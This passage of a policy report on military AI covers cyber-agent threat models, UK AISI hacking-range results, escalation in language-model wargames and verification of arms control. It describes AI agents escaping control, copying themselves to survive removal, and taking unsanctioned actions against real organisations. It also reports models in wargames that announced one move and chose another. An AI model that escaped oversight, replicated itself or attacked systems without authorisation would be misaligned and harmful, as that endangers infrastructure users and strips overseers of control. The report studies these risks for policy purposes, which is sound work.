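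Combining the talks would also complicate the bargaining. Russia wants a binding treaty on cyber operations but not on autonomous weapons. France has supported negotiations on autonomous weapons but opposes Russia's cyber draft, and the United States resists both treaties. In a single negotiation, Russia could refuse any limit on autonomous weapons unless other governments accepted its cyber treaty. Such a deal is conceivable, but under the consensus rule any government could block the whole agreement over either issue.

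## Is AI-enabled cyber attack dangerous enough to need common limits?

An agreement on cyber operations would be hard to reach, so governments need a good reason to attempt one. Dubber and Lazar (2025), of the Australian National University, offer one in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that a military cyber agent could escape control and cause a catastrophe by attacking supplies of electricity, water and fuel. Their definition of catastrophe comes from the American judge Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 220,000 people, near the lower end of his scale. The NotPetya cyber attack has no confirmed deaths, so Dubber and Lazar have to explain why an AI agent would be so much worse.

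### How an agent could cause a catastrophe

Their starting point is a comparison with armed robots. A robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself. The rest of the argument has four premises:

1. AI tools can already handle almost every stage of a cyber operation. The weakest part is deciding what to do once inside a network, and most of the remaining work is joining the tools into one agent.
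2. Governments will aim such agents at infrastructure, because threatening it is a way to coerce a rival. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if the state is destroyed or cut off.
3. Rivalry will push governments to field agents before they have tested them properly.
4. An agent could spread copies or parts of itself across many computers and replace any that defenders removed.

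Dubber and Lazar illustrate the first premise with an agent that a government orders to disrupt a foreign election. The agent chooses the target and timing itself, and erases the electoral commission's records eight days before the vote. This agent does what its owner wanted. The catastrophe would come from a similar agent that nobody controlled any longer, because a deployment went wrong or because it escaped during development. It could lie dormant most of the time and attack power or water systems intermittently, and removing every copy might mean rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

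One proposal for limiting AI-enabled cyber attacks has three parts. The first is to prevent the spread of AI agents that can carry out attacks. Governments should not leak these agents or give them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models that could power them. The second is for governments to fund research on detecting and disabling hostile agents. The third is for infrastructure operators to separate their networks and keep manual controls and offline backups.

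Dubber and Lazar reject a ban. They argue that cyber weapons are cheap, deniable and hard to inspect, and that the states and criminals most willing to take risks would ignore a ban. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent, but this reason is weaker because governments can fund defence while they negotiate. Their first recommendation is itself a limit on what states do, and it needs wide support because a leak from any one government could be enough to defeat it. Their advice therefore supports some common limits, though much narrower ones than a ban.

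### What the British tests measured

The best public evidence on the first premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated networks and gives a model a goal inside them. It published the first result below, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for a later version of that model.

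| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
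| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December. It had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A security company helped design the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review it. No one deliberately left a way in. The models received no instructions beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

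Twelve runs is a small sample, but 12 successes are hard to reconcile with a true success rate below about 78 per cent on that network. The result may not carry over to other networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections. The network had automated defences but no security staff or AI system responding to an intrusion. In a real company, a competent team would have had about 15 hours to notice the typical attack. A setup mistake by AISI's researchers also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without login credentials, so the December runs are weak evidence of how well these models can break in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI will separately test attacks that start inside and outside the next version of the network.

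Other features of the test may have understated the danger. AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Many real networks are probably also less secure than Zero Energy, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he says the test does not prove that they could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

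A second set of tests used real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", which shows that the models still have limits that a perfect score on Zero Energy might hide.

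These models are also improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. The first premise therefore looks largely right for company networks and is becoming plausible for industrial ones.

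### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then work out how to exploit it. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, it said the model was a leap forward in both skills. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence on each.

Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits known weaknesses. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview or using tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

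The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantages may be that it raises fewer false alarms overall and better judges which flaws matter. These advantages still save defenders and attackers a great deal of work.

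### What states have done so far

The documented cases involving states are less dramatic than the tests. In October 2025 OpenAI closed accounts that it linked to North Korean and Chinese hacking groups, which had used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and help develop malicious software (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks*, 2025). OpenAI called the Chinese group "technically competent but unsophisticated". The campaign that Anthropic reported a month later relied on AI much more, with Claude doing most of the work, but its purpose was also to steal information.

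These cases probably understate what governments do. AI companies can detect misuse only on their own services. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use has involved such services. A military unit that runs its own model on its own computers would not appear in any company's report.

Even so, the public cases give little support to the second premise, that states will aim autonomous agents at infrastructure. States have attacked infrastructure without them. In December 2015 hackers, whom Ukraine and Western governments linked to Russia, cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. But a government that wants to coerce a rival has to be able to call off the attack once the rival gives in, and it can't do that with an agent that nobody can recall. This problem doesn't apply to the "dead hand",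 which is meant to act when nobody is left to bargain, but an agent that retaliates by mistake could start the war it was supposed to deter. Dubber and Lazar show why a weak state might accept that risk, but they give no example of one that has.

The third premise, about haste, is better supported. The United States used Maven on a huge scale in Iran without publishing newer accuracy figures, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more patient with software that nobody outside the agency will see.

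### Could an agent escape and survive?

AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that a combination of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reached its production database. Four versions of Claude also breached other organisations' systems. In a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". After these events, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

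The incidents make an escape during development much easier to believe than when Dubber and Lazar wrote, but they are not evidence that an agent could survive its owners' attempts to shut it down, which the fourth premise requires. One obstacle to survival is the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can load. An agent built on such a model could run only on powerful machines, and the companies that own those machines have good reason to look for it.

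Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without being detected promptly, and that an agent could place full copies of itself only on machines with spare computing power. They concede that splitting a model among distant computers would make it slow, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years. They answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work alone by arguing that software can interpret a network more easily than a battlefield, and that NotPetya spread around the world without any AI.

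Even an attack that spread and survived would not cause a catastrophe on the scale of the tsunami unless power or water failed in many places at once and stayed off for weeks. In Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored the electricity within hours by operating equipment by hand. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain, and the third recommendation, to keep manual controls, would limit the damage even if that premise is right.

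### Patches, old equipment and the head start

The companies that build these models have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws in their software before others found them. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first members. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability and, days later, offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

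Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it. The curl result suggests that thoroughly checked software eventually has few flaws left for a stronger model to find. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said AI models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The British government has used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

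But finding a flaw helps only if someone installs the fix. Suppose a hospital installs each update 14 days after its release, and attackers need 10 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The hospital is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A large software company can probably manage that, but a hospital must first check that the update will not stop a machine a patient depends on.

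Some equipment cannot be repaired this way. In April Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that AI would expose obsolete technology that nobody can update, Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. Horne did not yet regard AI as a national security threat, because the models were "not finding new attacks". That reason no longer holds, because in December AISI watched the Astra models devise new techniques. In practice, operators can only disconnect old equipment, watch it closely or replace it, and replacing the controls of a power station or waterworks can take years.

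In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Their letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of these companies sell security products and so gain from such warnings, but the British agencies have no such interest and give much the same advice.

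### How the capability spreads

The head start ends when someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight.

In tests published in July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3, which AISI tested with its American counterpart, was further behind on one task, The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

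Moonshot tried to slow this spread with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar unfiltered one 90.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed twice as often but still succeeded about four times in five. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, so a developer probably cannot remove the ability without making the model worse at legitimate work.

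Someone who downloads the model might also train the missing material back in. AISI found that filtering worked well on open-weight biological models but did not necessarily withstand further training. Moonshot did not publish a comparable test for hacking, so it is unclear how long its precaution would last.

Filtering is still worth doing because many would-be attackers lack the skill or money to retrain a very large model. But governments have both, so filtering does little to limit military agents. Even a strict rule on publishing weights would mainly restrain criminals and poorer states.

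### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some weaknesses are in cryptography, the mathematics that scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank payments, private messages and military communications, so nearly everyone relies on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on a new signature scheme and on a weakened version of a standard cipher, but neither result affected a system in use.

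Later findings were more serious. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called these discoveries, together with progress on quantum computers, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, the NSA said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The two assessments are compatible if the weaknesses are real but hard to exploit today. None of the agencies named the affected systems.

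The government is responding by moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from quantum computers as well as ordinary ones, but the move will take time. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA warned that parts of some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase. The new methods also cannot protect data that a rival has already copied and is storing until it can decrypt it.

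On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a statement published by OpenAI that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They planned to move their own systems to the new cryptography by mid-2027 and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

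It is less clear whether Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped the research. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this to mean that tests were continuing. Perhaps the companies have stopped looking for new attacks but still check what each model can do before release.

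The NSA is also considering formal rules, according to the same Reuters report. The rules would require security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit the ability of commercial models to find cryptographic weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the rules to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

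The companies handled the disclosure fairly well by warning a government before criminals could learn the details. But the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. Other governments cannot know whether it would use early knowledge of a weakness to repair systems or to read their messages, and they have good reason to seek the same advantage. Because the same cryptography protects both sides, a rule that one country makes in secret is a poor substitute for a common one.

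### Evidence that would settle the question

Open models as capable as Astra, perhaps arriving in 2027, will be a hard test for defence. If successful attacks then rise sharply even on hospitals and utilities that install updates within hours, better security alone is not keeping up, but it probably is if the number of successful attacks stays level while attackers have much better tools. AISI could learn more, and sooner, by adding experienced security staff to its next simulated network. If they regularly caught the models within the first few hours, that would be strong evidence for relying on defence.

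Those results would mostly concern break-ins that criminals could also carry out, and no agreement between states would bind criminals. The case for common limits depends more on harm that only governments are likely to cause. That case would become much stronger if a state's agent spread beyond its target and shut down services in other countries, or if investigators found agents in several countries' power grids that could act without further orders. It would also become much stronger if tests on a sealed network proved that an agent could survive a determined effort to remove it.

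Defences would look sufficient against even a very capable AI agent if operators showed in realistic exercises that they could restore power and water by hand after losing all their computers. A few years without a serious attack would be much weaker evidence, because governments tend to save their best cyber weapons for war.

Current evidence does not justify a ban on military cyber agents, but some limits would cost little enough to adopt without waiting for more evidence. If the chance of a $1 trillion disaster were only one in 1,000 each year, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and a rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $100 million a year. It would cost most governments very little by comparison to promise not to give autonomous agents to proxy groups and not to release agents without enforceable limits on where they can go.

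## Does AI make conflicts more likely to escalate?

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. For example, if one state's cyber agent disabled another state's power grid, the second state might retaliate and do far more harm than the agent did. No known war has begun or spread because of an AI system, so the evidence consists of past accidents, simulated crises and arguments about how AI could turn a small clash into a large one.

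### Less time to decide

AI can speed up a crisis even if it makes no decisions. Suppose one state uses it to find and strike targets faster. A rival worries about losing its missiles or command posts before its leaders have agreed what to do, so it shortens its own procedures. It may let local commanders or software respond, or plan to strike first. When the first state learns of this, it also has reason to act sooner. This is a security dilemma in which both sides also give up the time they need to check whether an alarm is real.

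Time to think mattered in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, noticed that there were suspiciously few missiles and that radars had not detected them, as War on the Rocks recounts. He correctly reported a malfunction. Software might not have reached the same conclusion. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that engineers have very little real data on nuclear war to train such a system on.

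### Opposing systems that set each other off

Suppose two navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats that follow the same three rules: approach any vessel that comes within 500 metres, jam any vessel that keeps approaching, and fire on any vessel that jams. Tests among fishing boats would reveal little wrong with these rules. But when the two fleets meet, their boats approach each other, jam each other and then fire. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists encounters between autonomous vehicles, along with automated responses to cyber attacks, among the ways a machine could in effect start a war.

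Whether such an exchange grows depends on how forcefully each side responds, not on speed alone. If each response is 10 per cent stronger than the last, ten responses multiply the force by about 2.6, whether they take ten weeks or ten seconds. If each is 10 per cent weaker, the exchange dies away at any speed. But over ten weeks, someone would probably have time to notice the escalation and change the orders.

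The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was an accident of this kind in the stock market. According to US regulators, a fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The market lost around $1 trillion in value within minutes, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Then the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

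The crash ended because the futures exchange had authority over both buyers and sellers and could pause trading, and stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In war, nobody can order two hostile fleets to pause or undo a missile strike. But the comparison also exaggerates the danger in one respect, because trading programs across the market all reacted to the same prices, whereas opposing forces affect each other mainly where they meet, and boats run out of ammunition. A runaway exchange of attacks is therefore more likely between cyber defences or drone swarms than across a whole war.

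### Attacks that nobody ordered

A weapon controlled by software may fire across a border without anyone having ordered it to. The victim sees only the damage and can't tell whether the attack was ordered. The owner can explain that the system malfunctioned, but a deliberate attacker would say the same, so the victim may retaliate to be safe. The owner, knowing the first shot was an accident, then sees the retaliation as unprovoked.

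Such accidents do not always lead to war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India blamed a malfunction and later dismissed three officers. But the two countries were not in a crisis then. If the missile had landed during their four-day conflict in 2025, Pakistani commanders would have had much more reason to think the launch was deliberate. Dismissing the officers also helped India show that it was a mistake, and a government may have nobody to dismiss if software caused the error.

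### A lower political cost of fighting

Leaders usually suffer politically when their soldiers die. If drones do the fighting, a leader may approve a raid or patrol that would otherwise seem too risky, and more missions mean more chances of a clash.

On the other hand, a government has less reason to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike back but called off the attack, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

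These effects could cancel out. If losing a drone is a quarter as likely to start a fight as losing a crewed aircraft, but a government loses four times as many drones, the overall risk is about the same. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so it is unclear whether uncrewed weapons make war more likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether the models escalate conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with models that are now long out of date. In each game, one model played eight countries, which chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. The researchers ran each of five models through ten games in each of three scenarios, and scored every action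 from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

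However, a higher score does not always mean more violence. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without taking any violent actions, while Llama 2 averaged 4.44 despite taking some violent and even nuclear ones. The score adds up all of a country's actions, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many as Llama 2.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. In the game, the teams advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second half, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three GPT models played the same game separately, simulating whole teams.

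GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. Of the newer models, GPT-4 did so for only 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend using the AI weapon for automated targeting. After the misfire, the models differed from the experts, but in no clear direction.

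The models also reacted strangely to instructions. Telling GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The experts were also an imperfect standard, since their choices did not measurably depend on whether the AI weapon was accurate or its crew well trained.

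### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. Three models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, including one game for each model against itself. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

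The table leaves the three games of self-play out of the wins but includes them in the column on nuclear weapons.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and usually lost ground as a result. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply, and its typical peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 to 900. On that scale, 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war.

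None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had described its attack as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Some models planned to exploit this confusion by letting a rival think they were reckless.

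### What games can show about real commands

Payne's figures do not measure how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war. His rules produced a winner in every game, even after all-out nuclear war, which in reality would ruin both countries. Some players also read in their instructions that "this opportunity may not come again", which gave them a reason not to wait. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

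The games are better at showing how a model might fail. A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour drastically, and a list of priorities changed GPT-3.5's. These findings are more useful than any of the percentages, because they don't depend on every detail of the imaginary crisis being realistic. They also mean that an army could test a model in calm exercises, find it cautious, and get very different advice in an emergency. Payne makes a similar point about safety tests in general.

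None of these experiments tested the most likely use, in which a leader reads a model's advice alongside advice from generals and diplomats. Researchers could give the same crisis to many teams of officers, let half the teams consult a model, and compare their decisions. That would provide much better evidence than more games between models.

### Better warning, and leaders who keep control

AI could also calm a crisis. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, argues that more accurate processing of satellite and radar data could reduce false alarms. An earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), mentions the argument that better early warning would give leaders more time to think.

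Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days (about 27 years), and the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. About 99 in 100 alarms are then false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 91 in 100 would still be false. AI would have prevented nine in ten chances to start a war by mistake, a large benefit. But officers who had never seen the system fail would be more likely to trust an alarm, even though it would probably be false.

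AI that improves intelligence has a similar drawback. It can reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack. But if it can also track the rival's mobile missile launchers, the rival may fear losing them in a surprise attack and keep them ready to fire.

Leaders also have strong reasons to keep major decisions for themselves. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to avoid automating a nuclear launch. This is a good reason to doubt that machines will openly take over decisions about war, but they could still influence those decisions through advice. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake a language model's fluent answers for careful judgement and defer to them. A person would then still formally decide, much as officers reportedly did with Lavender's target lists.

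### Nuclear threats backed by a machine

The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker, so launching the missiles still required a person.

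A government might want to remove human judgment from the decision to carry out its threats, to make them more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so the other side may think the threat is a bluff. A computer would carry it out anyway unless people had programmed it not to.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other a computer launches automatically. They surveyed three groups:

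- 800 members of the public in 2023. Their average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat was about 12 percentage points higher in the automated version. The share who strongly opposed defying Russia was 20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the other version.
- About 1,060 members of the public in 2024. Automation again made the threat more credible, but this time it had no statistically significant effect on willingness to back down.
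- 117 members of Parliament in 2024. They put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet their support for defying Russia was nine points lower in the automated one.

Schwartz and Horowitz later called these effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). Survey respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies that the machine was switched on. A government without such a machine could also bluff. Still, even a modest advantage might tempt a leader who was losing a war.

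### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

If a government finds a foreign agent in its nuclear command network and assumes that the agent is there to block a launch order, it may launch while it still can, give more junior officers the authority to launch, or automate the launch. Each of these responses makes a mistaken war more likely.

Players in wargames have chosen some of these options. In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider said that in many of her games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to fully automate nuclear launch. Others delegated the decision to officers at missile sites. The games were short and stressful, and players seldom explained how the automation would work. But the games suggest that people who would reject automated launch in peacetime might want it once they feared losing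 control.

An intruder could also forge a warning of attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a third party might do something like this to start a war between its enemies. An autonomous agent could also cause a crisis by accident. Armed forces use some of the same satellites and communication links for conventional and nuclear operations, so an agent sent after a conventional target might end up in a nuclear network. Its operators might learn of the mistake only when the network's owner reacted. AI can also help a country defend its command systems by finding weaknesses before an intruder does.

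### The General Assembly's 2025 resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that nuclear-armed states use for command and communications. It also urges those states to publish policies stating that AI will not autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but China, India and Pakistan voted against it.

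Three of the opponents, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, complain in their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and they repeat their commitment to human control. The complaint is partly fair, because the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not more accurate warning of an attack. It is still a weak reason to vote against a non-binding text whose main demand is so close to their own policy.

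ORF thinks the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that could constrain them later. This is plausible because the resolution covers whole command systems, not only the decision to launch. The United States, Russia and China have all shown interest in using AI for early warning, targeting and advice to commanders. The United States also objects to UN control of AI in general.

Russia's motives are harder to judge. It wants to confine talks on military AI to UN bodies that work by consensus, and that alone would explain its vote. But Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so it may also want to avoid being bound by one.

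Even if every government promised to keep humans in control, much would remain unsettled, because governments have not agreed on what having a human "in the loop" means. In American practice, it has meant that a person checks the information from warning systems and makes the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. A president with six minutes to decide and only one AI-written assessment to read could meet most definitions.

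### Which uses carry the highest risk

Automated nuclear launch is the most dangerous use of AI in conflict, although few governments seem likely to adopt it. Early-warning systems have given false alarms before, and if launch were automated, a single false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Autonomous cyber agents in or near nuclear command networks are probably the more immediate danger. States already break into each other's networks, and AI agents can now do much of that work. A government might take this risk without realising it by giving an agent too much freedom to choose its own route through a network.

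Weapons and cyber defences that retaliate against another state without a person's approval come next. The flash crash shows how trading programs can amplify each other's reactions, but there is less evidence about what opposing military systems would do. A compulsory pause before any retaliation would remove much of the danger. It would do little harm after a network intrusion, but a warship cannot wait while missiles are approaching. Shooting down a missile is much less likely to widen a war than firing back at whoever launched it, so a rule could let systems intercept missiles automatically but require a person to approve return fire.

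The evidence on language models as crisis advisers is weaker because it comes from artificial games, but it still justifies caution. An army that wants such an adviser should test it under deadlines, from losing positions and after accidental attacks, the conditions in which Payne's models behaved worst.

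## Can compliance be verified?

A government could promise that a person will approve all return fire, then break the promise by changing a setting, and its rivals might never find out. Verification, or checking that other parties keep an agreement, was a central dispute in nuclear arms control. It has played a much smaller part in the debate on autonomous weapons, as Altmann noted in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

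### Why there is so little to inspect

Nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and point out that AI has no comparable test. Researchers cannot yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that other experts would all accept.

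Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that converting a weapon that waits for a person's approval into a fully autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Few armies would let foreigners read their control software. Even if one did, its engineers could upload a different version after the inspectors left. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching workers cut it up, but watching someone delete a program proves little because code is easy to copy and hide.

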